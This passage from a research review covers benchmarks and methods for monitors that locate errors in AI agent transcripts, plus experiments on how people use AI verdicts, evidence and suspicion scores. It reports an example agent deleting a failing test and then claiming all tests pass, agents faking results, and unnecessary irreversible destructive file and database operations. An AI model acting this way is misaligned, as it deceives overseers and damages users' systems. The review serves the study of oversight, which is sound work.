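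Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, flagged few software runs. It flagged only about 17% of the correct runs but missed two-thirds of the failures, and it named the right step in 7.2% of failed runs. Among the failures it flagged, it named the right step at most 23% of the time, not far below GPT-5.5's rate. A low localization score can therefore partly reflect how rarely a judge flags any run at all.

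Training on step labels helps monitors locate the first mistake. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, did so more accurately than the much larger general models. Most steps in a run are correct, so the reward had to discourage the model from labeling every step as correct. Averaging its recall on correct steps and its recall on faulty steps would have given that strategy a score of 0.5 for its step labels. The researchers multiplied the two recalls instead, which gives it a score of 0.

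### Research, customer service and code

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, built TELBench from 1,000 transcripts of agents that search the web and write an answer. They divided each transcript into about 12 spans, each covering one small goal such as checking a source. A span is faulty if it introduces or relies on a mistaken or unsupported claim that affects the answer. Two language models proposed faulty spans, and two experts checked the proposals and added any they thought were missing. Starting from the models' proposals may still tilt the labels toward faults that language models notice.

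The best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a procedure called DRIFT, which lists the agent's claims, checks whether the transcript supports each one, and traces which later spans depend on the unsupported ones. With DRIFT, the model's F1 for marking faulty spans was 54.9%, but it found the first faulty span in only 24.1% of transcripts. Without DRIFT, it scored 21.9% and 11.3% on these two measures. On the 400 transcripts that Wang, Feng and colleagues classed as hard, DRIFT's first-span accuracy fell to 12.0%.

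Qi and colleagues built a benchmark, TrajErrBench, from 486 failed runs, 400 from customer service and similar work and 86 from programming. Three people labeled each run, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. For each suspected error, Qi and colleagues' monitor, TrajDebug, must quote both the agent's mistaken claim or action and the instruction or earlier result that it contradicts. It then checks whether the agent later repaired the error, and chooses the decisive error from those that still mattered at the end.

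TrajDebug named the right step in 52.8% of the customer-service runs and 24.4% of the programming runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked directly for the step, got 52.5% and 17.4%, which is one fewer customer-service run and six fewer programming runs. TrajDebug's underlying model, Qwen3-235B, scored 42.8% and 17.4% when asked directly, so TrajDebug's lead over it is larger on the customer-service runs and the same on the programming runs. Removing the stage that collects the quotations cut TrajDebug's accuracy to 46.3% and 20.9%.

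A failed run usually contains many mistakes besides the decisive one. Annotators working for Qi and colleagues marked every error in 50 failed runs from older benchmarks and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agent later repaired 62%. Another 31%, about two per run, persisted until the end. A monitor can therefore point to a genuine, unrepaired mistake and still miss the decisive one.

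Wang, Xie and Huo's benchmark, RootSE, consists of the 102 programming runs left after filtering. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the step directly, it named the right one in 24.5% of runs. Their monitor, TrajAudit, raised this to 52.0% with the same model and reached 55.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. TrajAudit starts from the failing test, guesses which phase of the work went wrong, and hides most tool outputs unless the model requests them. Without the initial guess, accuracy fell to 34.3%. TrajAudit needs a failing test to make that guess, and the agent in the deleted-test example had removed the test.

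| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average length | Kappa for the step | Best exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, program-assembled | 126 | 9 steps | – | 45–50%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 |
| Traverse, software | 306 | 28 steps | 0.73 | 26.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Traverse, terminal | 541 | 33 steps | 0.73 | 32.3%, GPT-5.5 |
| Traverse, science | 38 | 10 steps | 0.73 | 63.2%, GPT-5.5 |
| TELBench | 1,000 (faulty, not all failed) | 12 spans | – | 24.1%, DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
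| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29 steps | 0.91 | 52.8%, TrajDebug with Qwen3-235B |
| TrajErrBench, programming | 86 | 120 steps | 0.67 | 24.4%, TrajDebug with Qwen3-235B |
| RootSE | 102 | 52 steps | 0.78 | 55.9%, TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The Traverse rows cover only general-purpose models and leave out Scout. The monitors and the information they received differ from row to row, so the last column isn't a ranking of difficulty. Even so, no score reaches two-thirds, and human agreement is high enough that vague labels can't explain all of the shortfall.

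### Early mistakes, late answers

Monitors do worst on mistakes near the start of a run. TrajAudit's accuracy was 19–26%, depending on the model, when the labeled step fell in the first fifth of a run, and 54–57% when it fell in the middle. When TrajAudit named the wrong step, it chose one after the labeled step in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps.

Wang, Xie and Huo give two explanations for why monitors name a step that is too late. The agent may commit to a bad plan before it changes any code, and the monitor then picks the later step where the plan first has a visible effect. Or the agent may make an early mistake in the code that causes damage no one notices at first, and the monitor picks the step where the damage becomes obvious. If the agent in the deleted-test example misdiagnosed the bug at step 12, a monitor that makes this error would probably name one of the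 useless edits that followed, or the deletion.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe the same problem in monitors that score each step and report the highest. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover went wrong as well. Those attempts can look worse than the click that caused them. The remedy they propose is to pass some of the suspicion backward. If $S_i$ is the original score of step $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ measures how heavily a later step $t$ draws on it, the new score is

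$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion to pass back. The weights come from a language model's attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text affects how the model processes a later one. Suppose the misdiagnosis at step 12 scores 0.30 and the deletion at step 41 scores 0.83. If the steps that draw on step 12 have a weighted average of 0.70, and those that draw on step 41 average 0.10, then with $\gamma = 1$ the new scores are 1.00 and 0.93, so the misdiagnosis now ranks first.

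With this method, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, found the decisive step in 47.6% of the program-assembled Who&When runs and 34.5% of the hand-built ones. When simply asked for the step, the same model scored 17.5% and 11.5%. The method needs no step labels for its reference data, but tuning its settings did use some. The test covered half of the runs, including about 63 of the program-assembled ones, so a comparison with GPT-5.5's 45.2% on all 126 is only rough.

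### Do longer transcripts make it harder?

Monitors usually name the right step less often in longer runs, but the evidence is less clear than the papers' summaries suggest. Qi and colleagues grouped runs by length across several benchmarks. TrajDebug stayed above 20% accuracy on the longest runs, while the other methods they tested fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest. The longer runs also contained more mistakes that were not decisive, so there were more wrong answers to choose from.

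In Traverse, the best score falls from 63.2% on science runs averaging 10 steps to 26.8% on software runs averaging 28. But the kind of work also changes, and the best score is higher on terminal runs than on software runs, even though the terminal runs are longer. Rahman and colleagues say that localization errors are also largest on the longest transcripts within each kind of work, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

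RootSE contains only programming tasks, which removes some of this confusion, and accuracy there did not simply decline as runs got longer. TrajAudit was right in 46.7% of runs with 53 to 70 steps and in 55.0% of runs with 71 or more. The best competing method also improved, from 30.0% to 35.0%. With 102 runs split into several groups, a few lucky answers could produce a rise of that size, but these results don't support a rule that every extra step lowers accuracy.

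### What counts as a right answer

All the exact scores above treat a monitor that is one step off as completely wrong. Researchers often report a second score that accepts any answer within a few steps. A third possibility is to accept any step on the causal chain that runs from the first mistake to the final failure. Suppose that annotators have marked step 41 in the deleted-test example:

| Step the monitor names | Exact step | Within three steps | Same causal chain |
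|---|---|---|---|
| 41, deletes the test | Right | Right | Right |
| 38, opens the test file | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 60, reports that all tests pass | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Scoring with a tolerance counts step 38 as a correct answer, although the step is harmless, because it is near the deletion, and counts the false report as an incorrect one. The practical justification is that a reviewer who reads around step 38 will soon reach the deletion.

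Tolerance also makes guessing more successful, especially in short runs. If the labeled step and the guess are both random, the chance that they lie within $k$ steps of each other in a run of $n$ steps is

$$\frac{n + 2\sum_{d=1}^{k}(n-d)}{n^2}$$

In a nine-step run, a random guess has a 63% chance of landing within three steps of the right one. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, reading the whole transcript at once without the task's solution, came that close on 69.8% of the program-assembled Who&When runs, which is barely better than guessing. It named the exact step on 16.7%. In a 28-step run, the chance of guessing within three steps is about 23%, so GPT-5.5's 48.7% on Traverse's software runs is stronger evidence that a monitor can roughly locate the right step.

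The scoring rule can change which method does better. On the hand-built Who&When runs, GPT-4o named the exact step in 17.2% of cases when it judged the steps one after another, and in 5.2% when it read the whole run at once. When answers within three steps of the correct one also counted, reading the whole run at once scored 36.2% and judging the steps one after another scored 24.1%.

Bi and colleagues examined why their monitor, AgentScope, did no better than simple prompting on some Who&When runs. Some transcripts had several plausible failure points, including the first mistake, the moment its effects showed, and the point where it determined the outcome. Who&When's annotators generally marked the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the fault that best explains the bad outcome. With GPT-5.1, many of the AgentScope answers scored as wrong were later steps in the same chain, such as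 submitting the wrong answer.

To get clearer labels, Bi and colleagues inserted faults into 303 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. AgentScope named the exact step in 28–35% of these runs, depending on the model and on whether it had the task's solution. Ambiguous labels therefore explain only part of the difficulty. The test favors AgentScope, because the researchers chose the faults from the same list of failure types that it checks for.

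TELBench comes closest to scoring the whole chain of errors, since its annotators marked both the span that introduced a mistake and the later spans that relied on it. DRIFT scored 54.9% for all faulty spans and 24.1% for the first one, based on the same answers to the same transcripts. The two scores are different kinds of measure, but they suggest that a monitor is much better at finding some of the faulty spans than at finding the first one.

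A monitor can also explain the cause correctly without naming the right step. On RootSE, Wang, Xie and Huo compared each monitor's explanation with the annotators' explanation. Sonnet 4.5, asked directly, gave the right explanation in 42.4% of runs but the right step in 24.5%. With TrajAudit, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step more often (55.9%) than it gave the right explanation (45.9%). A language model graded the explanations and agreed with human graders 93.3% of the time.

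### Honest mistakes

Most agents in these benchmarks tried to do the task and made mistakes, such as misreading instructions, searching for the wrong thing or editing the wrong file. The scores therefore don't measure how well a monitor would find deliberate misconduct, such as sabotaging a program and hiding the change.

Who&When, TrajErrBench and RootSE also contain only failed runs and define the decisive error in terms of that failure, but a harmful run can still pass. Rahman and colleagues checked their transcripts, including those of solved tasks, for unsafe actions and found 65, most of them serious and destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. They also found agents that faked results. The localization scores for Traverse are for finding the first mistake in a run, not these actions.

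Misconduct might be easier to locate than a bad plan, because an act like deleting a test is a single visible command. It might also be harder, because an agent that hides what it is doing will not leave a trail of error messages. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats failures that arise naturally as a separate problem from deliberate manipulation by an attacker, such as planting false documents for an agent to retrieve. It reports that methods for tracing such attacks worked poorly on ordinary agent failures. Accuracy on ordinary failures may not carry over to attacks either.

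## Do people judge more accurately with evidence or with a verdict and a confidence score?

Monitors often name the wrong step, so their users need to notice when that happens. The closest experiments come from fact-checking, where an AI assistant can give a person either its verdict and a confidence score or only the evidence, leaving the person to decide.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view counted as the truth. An example of the type, made up by the researchers, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," from an answer about why some lakes are green.

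The assistant was another version of Gemini, which the researchers had trained to check facts in a fixed sequence of steps. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it was always between 0.5 and 1.

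Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers focused on those 280 because they wanted to know whether an assistant that was less accurate than its users could still help them.

The experiment had ten groups of about 72 people each, with nobody in more than one group. One group had no help from the assistant. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, ranging from search results alone to the full output. The last group saw a debate made up of two full outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was not. Everyone could also search the web themselves.

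The paper reports the accuracy of the group without help as 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure fits the paper's breakdown of results by whether the AI was right, so evidence probably raised accuracy by six points rather than four.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
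| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The other two figures in the last row imply the 45%.)

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People who saw search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7%, and people who saw the debate scored 64.9%. Neither score differs significantly from the score without help. Selecting the relevant sentences therefore seems to have mattered, although the difference between search results alone and selected evidence was not itself significant. People were significantly more accurate with quoted evidence than with the debate or with a verdict and a confidence score, but not significantly more accurate than with the fuller output in the last row.

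The result is also less secure than it looks. If evidence had no effect, a difference this large between people given evidence and people given no help would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. Under a strict correction for nine comparisons, the 2% figure would have to be below 0.6%.

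### Measuring over-reliance

A person who agrees with a wrong verdict has not necessarily relied on it. In this experiment, people working alone made more errors on the sentences that the AI got wrong (38.5%) than on those it got right (28.7%). They had never seen its verdicts, so those sentences must simply have been harder. To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues therefore took only the sentences that the AI got wrong and compared people's accuracy with and without help:

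$$O = P(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI wrong, no help}) - P(\text{person right} \mid \text{AI wrong, help})$$

A positive $O$ means the help made people's judgments worse. For quoted evidence, $O$ was 61.5 − 64.0, or −2.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For evidence with reasoning and verdicts, it was about 16.5 points.

A verdict with only a confidence score also made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. This happened even though no score on these sentences was above 62%, the display described 65% as "low," and people had read several warnings that the assistant could be wrong. A verdict on its own did not make people significantly less accurate.

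Under-reliance is the opposite error, which the researchers measured as how often people misjudged a sentence that the AI got right. People did best with the fuller output, misjudging 14% of these sentences. With evidence they misjudged 20.7%, which means many people saw good quotations and still reached the wrong answer.

Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in the measure of over-reliance. The measure sorts sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, but people in the evidence group never saw that verdict. The assistant may have found accurate quotations and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. In that case people had good evidence, and their accuracy shows little about how they would cope with bad evidence. Testing that would require sorting the sentences by the quality of the quotations.

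Whether a form of help raises accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that it adds $g$ points to people's accuracy when the AI is right and costs them $l$ points when it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the items, the net change is

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

Quoted evidence raised people's accuracy by 8.0 points when the AI was right ($g$ = 8.0) and by 2.5 points when it was wrong ($l$ = −2.5). The fuller output raised accuracy by about 14.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16.5 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 60.5% of the time ($a$ = 0.605), evidence adds 5.8 points overall and the fuller output adds 2.4. If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate AI, the fuller output would help more than evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that some fuller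 forms of help did better than evidence where the AI was more confident. Testing on the 280 hardest sentences therefore favored evidence.

### Leaving the confident verdicts to the AI

Jain and colleagues also used the confidence score to decide who should judge each sentence. If the score was above 0.62, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise, several people judged the sentence and the majority decided.

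| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise unaided people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with quoted evidence | 91.3% |

The arithmetic is simple. People judged 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, and on the rest the AI was right about 92.4% of the time. If $h$ is the accuracy of whoever judges the 280, then

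$$A = 0.854 \times 0.924 + 0.146\,h$$

The AI alone was right on 60.5% of those sentences, which gives it an overall accuracy of 87.7%. Majorities of unaided people were right on 71.3% of them, and majorities of people with evidence were right on 84.5%. Evidence therefore raised the majorities' accuracy on those sentences by 13 points, but they make up only a seventh of all the sentences, so overall accuracy rises by two points.

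The division works only if the confidence score identifies the sentences that people judge more accurately than the AI. It did here, because the AI's accuracy fell steeply as its confidence fell, while people's accuracy fell much less. The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported accuracy, so the benefit might be smaller on new sentences.

Individuals with evidence were right 75.1% of the time in that round, and combining their answers by vote raised accuracy to 84.5%. A team reviewing agents would need several people per transcript to get the same benefit.

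Some of the improvement from 89.3% unaided to 91.3% with evidence may come from practice. The unaided judgments came from the first round of the study, while those with evidence came from a later round that the researchers opened to everyone who had taken part before.

### What practice changed

A third wave of experiments used the same pool of people, who by then had more experience. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly worse than people with no help.

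The division of labor still worked. Its overall accuracy was 90.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences unaided, 90.5% when they had the evidence, and 88.9% when they had the full output. Each sentence had fewer ratings than in the first round, so comparisons of majority votes across rounds are rough, but comparisons within the third wave are sound.

A practiced fact-checker can probably find the relevant pages alone, and so gains little when an assistant supplies them. But the assistant can still talk that person out of a correct answer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people improve. A team that tested its review screen on new staff therefore has reason to test it again a few months later.

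Offering people a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a separate test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. People working alone then scored 67.1% instead of 61.4% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but people who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than them on those sentences. The bonus also narrowed the advantage of quoted evidence to 72.4% against 68.9%, which was no longer significant.

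Every form of assistance made people slower than working alone. Bare search results slowed them most, perhaps because they had the most to read.

### Passages or explanations

In an earlier comparison, explanations saved a lot of time. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people claims written to be hard to check. Some people saw only the claim. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of whether the claim was true and why, or both.

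| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with passages as with explanations, but people made different mistakes. When the explanation was wrong, they did much worse than people who had only the claim. By the formula above, people would be equally accurate with explanations and passages if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. It was right on 78% of the claims, which is why the totals were so close. The break-even point was similar in the other experiment, at 74%, which is encouraging because the two experiments used different people, claims and models. Both estimates are still rough, especially the 70%, which comes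 from groups of only 16 people.

Some people told Si and colleagues that ChatGPT's explanations were convincing because they contained quotations from the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. He ranked fifth, but when ChatGPT was asked to argue that the claim was true, it attributed the third-place ranking to Wikipedia. A person who had only the explanation could not check that on the screen.

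When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a true claim false and then listed facts that supported the claim. Such contradictions are easy to spot without outside knowledge, but a better model would make fewer of them, so its remaining wrong explanations would be harder to catch.

Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not reliably keep them from being misled. Their accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got wrong was 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small, but it resembles the DeepMind result, in which adding reasoning and verdicts to good evidence made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

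Si and colleagues also gave people arguments both for and against each claim. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% on the other claims, because people had to decide which argument to believe. As in the DeepMind debate, presenting both sides reduced over-reliance but left people less able to benefit when the AI was right.

### Will people look at the evidence?

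Evidence can only help people who read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents on the same screen with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

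People could accept the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The researchers had planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people consider the AI's output.

Even so, people said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1% and the certainty figure in 31.0%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and only 10–28% of people clicked. Having the documents on the same screen probably explains much of the difference.

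People accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Explanations did better here than in Si and colleagues' study. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because their explanations included quotes from the documents and reasoning about how each passage bore on the verdict, so a reader could compare the passage with the reasoning. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic that way.

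Explanations led people to read less. In the group without them, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. People who trusted the AI less also tended to use the evidence more, though the link was weak.

The experiment can't show whether evidence makes people more accurate, because every group had it. It also can't measure over-reliance the way Jain and colleagues do. People accepted 35.7% of wrong verdicts, but without an unaided group, we can't know how many of them would have made the same mistake alone. Participants could also answer "more research" without deciding whether the claim was true.

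The researchers had also removed the names of the documents' sources. Some people then judged reliability by other signs, and treated documents with statistics as more respectable. Agent transcripts contain plenty of similarly precise-looking text, such as counts of passing tests.

### Where verdicts helped more

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports a very different result with hotel reviews. Half of the reviews were genuine, and earlier researchers had paid people to invent the other half. A simple statistical model classified the reviews correctly 87% of the time based on the words they contained. Groups of 80 people tried the same task with various kinds of help.

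| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and the model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Without help, people were about as accurate as chance. Highlighting the ten words the model weighted most heavily, without showing its label, improved their accuracy only slightly. Showing the label helped much more, and also telling people how accurate the model was helped further. Every group was still less accurate than the model alone.

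PsyPost describes a similar loss in an experiment on lie detection. People working with an AI that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. They were especially likely to overrule the AI when it predicted a lie. The article's headline attributes this to a reluctance to accuse anyone of lying. A reviewer may feel less of that reluctance about a coding agent. In tasks of this kind, under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance.

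Lai and Tan also found that people's trust responded to things that should not have affected it. Shading random words next to the label significantly increased how often people followed the model, to 73.4%, though shading the words that mattered increased it more, to 78.7%. Telling people that the model was right about 50% of the time also made them follow it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy, but this effect disappeared when they were also told that this meant "5 out of 10 times." A reviewer might likewise be less likely to trust a score of "0.83" too much if the screen showed how many of the last hundred transcripts with that score had turned out to be bad.

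A possible objection to this experiment is that the model was so much better than the people that anything leading them to follow it more often would have raised accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, including two on hotel reviews. They found that in all eight, the AI alone did better than people with the AI. They then ran experiments with 1,626 people, using an AI matched to people's accuracy. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

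On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even when an expert had written them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about five points even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to see.

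Several people had developed their own rules, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. Feedback on the screen after every answer helped them do this by showing whether they had been right. But someone reviewing an agent's work may not learn for months, or ever, that a transcript they cleared was bad.

### What people could check

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used "explanation" and "evidence" for different things.

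| Study | AI alone | People alone | Help other than a verdict | Could people check the answer with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 280 hard sentences | 60.5% | 67.3% | Quotations from the web | Often |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 59% | Ten paragraphs from Wikipedia | Usually |
| Lai and Tan | 87% | 51.1% | Shaded words in the review | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 84% | 82% | Shaded words in the review | Yes, but they had the review anyway |

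A quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is true, but there is no comparable evidence for the hotel reviews. If the model shades the word "my," readers learn that the model gave it weight, but the word does not prove that anyone invented the review. The shading also did not show whether a word counted for or against the review, because that would have revealed the label, so people could only choose whether to trust the model.

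In the beer reviews, people could check the AI's answer by reading a short text already in front of them, so the shading could save them time but gave them no new information. Bansal and colleagues also gave a verdict and a confidence score to everyone who had any help. Their results show that explanations add little to a verdict, but they do not show how accurately people would have judged with evidence alone.

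Evidence therefore seems most useful when a person can judge it independently and would not otherwise have had it, while a verdict is most useful when the AI is much more accurate than the person and there is nothing to check.

Evidence should help with the deleted test, because a reviewer can compare the quoted command with the company's rule. The reviewer could read the whole transcript, as people could with the beer reviews, but probably won't. Other faults are more like the hotel reviews. If a monitor reports a subtle security hole in an agent's code, pointing out the line won't help much if the reviewer can't follow the code.

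### From verdicts to suspicion scores

A suspicion score such as 0.83 combines a verdict with a confidence score. The DeepMind condition that showed people only those two things is the nearest equivalent, and it made their judgments less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Monitoring differs from these experiments in how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts, only about 15% of the flagged ones were really bad, and none of the experiments had so many false alarms. If reviewers read a flag as a verdict of "bad," that verdict is right far less often than the 70–74% at which verdicts began to help in the fact-checking experiments. Reviewers would presumably notice this and start to discount the flags, so they might dismiss real faults instead of accepting false ones.

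Dividing the work by confidence doesn't carry over directly either. If a suspicion score $s$ is a calibrated probability, the monitor's confidence is $s$ or $1-s$, whichever is larger. Under the DeepMind rule, people would judge only the transcripts that scored between 0.38 and 0.62. The transcript with the deleted test scored 0.83, so the monitor's verdict would stand without human review. That may be acceptable for clearing harmless transcripts, but a team that wants a person to confirm every accusation would also have to send high-scoring transcripts for review and check that the scores are calibrated.

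Quoted evidence is like a marked step because the reviewer can look up the words and draw their own conclusion. But the people who benefited from evidence in the DeepMind experiment saw quotations without a verdict, and those quotations could support or contradict the sentence. A monitor's report such as "Step 41: deletes a test, which the instructions forbid" includes a verdict, so it is closer to the version with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, which produced the most over-reliance.

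A monitor could come closer to the version that worked. In the run where the user had asked the agent to delete a duplicate test, it could quote the rule, the deletion and the user's request, and let the reviewer decide whether the agent had done wrong. If the monitor had missed the request, its quotations would all wrongly suggest misconduct. The fact-checkers could search the web for what the assistant had left out, but a reviewer would have to search the transcript and may not think to look beyond the quoted steps.

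Professional transcript reviewers probably resemble the practiced fact-checkers more than the beginners, which suggests that quotations would do little to improve their accuracy. But the fact-checkers always knew which sentence to judge. A reviewer who has 60 steps to read and isn't told where to look must first find the deletion.

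## What happens when code reviewers are pointed to particular lines?

In code review, one programmer reads another's proposed change before it becomes part of a shared program. The reviewer comments on particular lines, and the author replies or revises the code. Companies have added automated warnings to this process for more than a decade. Some warnings covered a whole file and others a single line, so code review provides evidence of how people respond to both kinds in their ordinary work.

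### A warning on the whole file

In 2011, Google started warning its reviewers about files that were likely to contain bugs. A program ranked files by how many past changes had fixed bugs in them, giving more weight to recent fixes, and marked the top 10%. Reviewers saw the warning when they opened a change to one of those files. Google's engineers wrote in the announcement, which a blog reposted as *What's the problem?* (2011), that they hoped reviewers would spend more time on such files or hand them to someone more experienced.

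Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, found that bug-prediction warnings produced no identifiable change in developers' behavior. Peters (2013), in a review with the same title, describes three requirements that the researchers had drawn from conversations with Google developers. A prediction should suggest something to do, have an obvious reason, and favor files that are causing trouble now. The warnings met the last two requirements but didn't suggest anything to do, and Lewis and colleagues blamed the lack of change on that omission.

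*Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes a fuller explanation from the person who wrote Google's announcement. Some developers already knew that a file was troublesome and others didn't, but the warning gave neither group a way to improve it. The writer compared the warning to a programming tool that reports that some code is probably buggy without showing where. Fixing a bug didn't clear the warning either, because the file had still been buggy recently. Google switched the system off, partly because it risked drowning out warnings that developers could act on.

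The ranking seems to have been reasonable. Developers had judged the underlying algorithm fairly good at finding bad code, and some teams used its reports to decide which files to rewrite. Scores are useful for choosing among files, but the warning appeared after the reviewer had already opened one. It also reflected only the file's past, not the change under review, so the missing line number may not fully explain why the warning failed.

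Meta has since had more success by combining a risk score with other measures. Its Diff Risk Score is a language model's estimate of the probability that a proposed change will cause a production incident. For the riskiest 5% of changes, the review screen shows a warning and highlights the snippets that look dangerous. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports a five-week randomized trial on 15,794 of these changes. About half went through standard review. For the rest, the system assigned an additional reviewer with relevant experience, and a change's author had to give a reason for trying to go ahead without an expert's approval.

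The new procedure produced 6% more comments and 9% more long comments. Authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to completing it rose by only 0.45%. So a score can change what people do if the company attaches an action to it. But an extra reviewer would probably add comments to any change, risky or not, and the trial didn't separate that effect from the effect of the score. The trial also didn't count bugs, so a lower final score may mean that the author removed a fault, or only that the model rates the new version as safer.

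### Twenty-nine developers, three kinds of review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how code reviewers perform when the help they get points to particular lines. They planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. Some of the issues were logic errors, but most were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program. Twenty-nine people with professional experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions.

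In one condition, developers reviewed the code without any initial comments. In another, they started with comments that ChatGPT wrote using GPT-4, and the editor attached each comment to the relevant passage. To imitate a perfect tool in the third condition, the researchers wrote comments on every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that the whole review was automatic. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own.

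| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept, average | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
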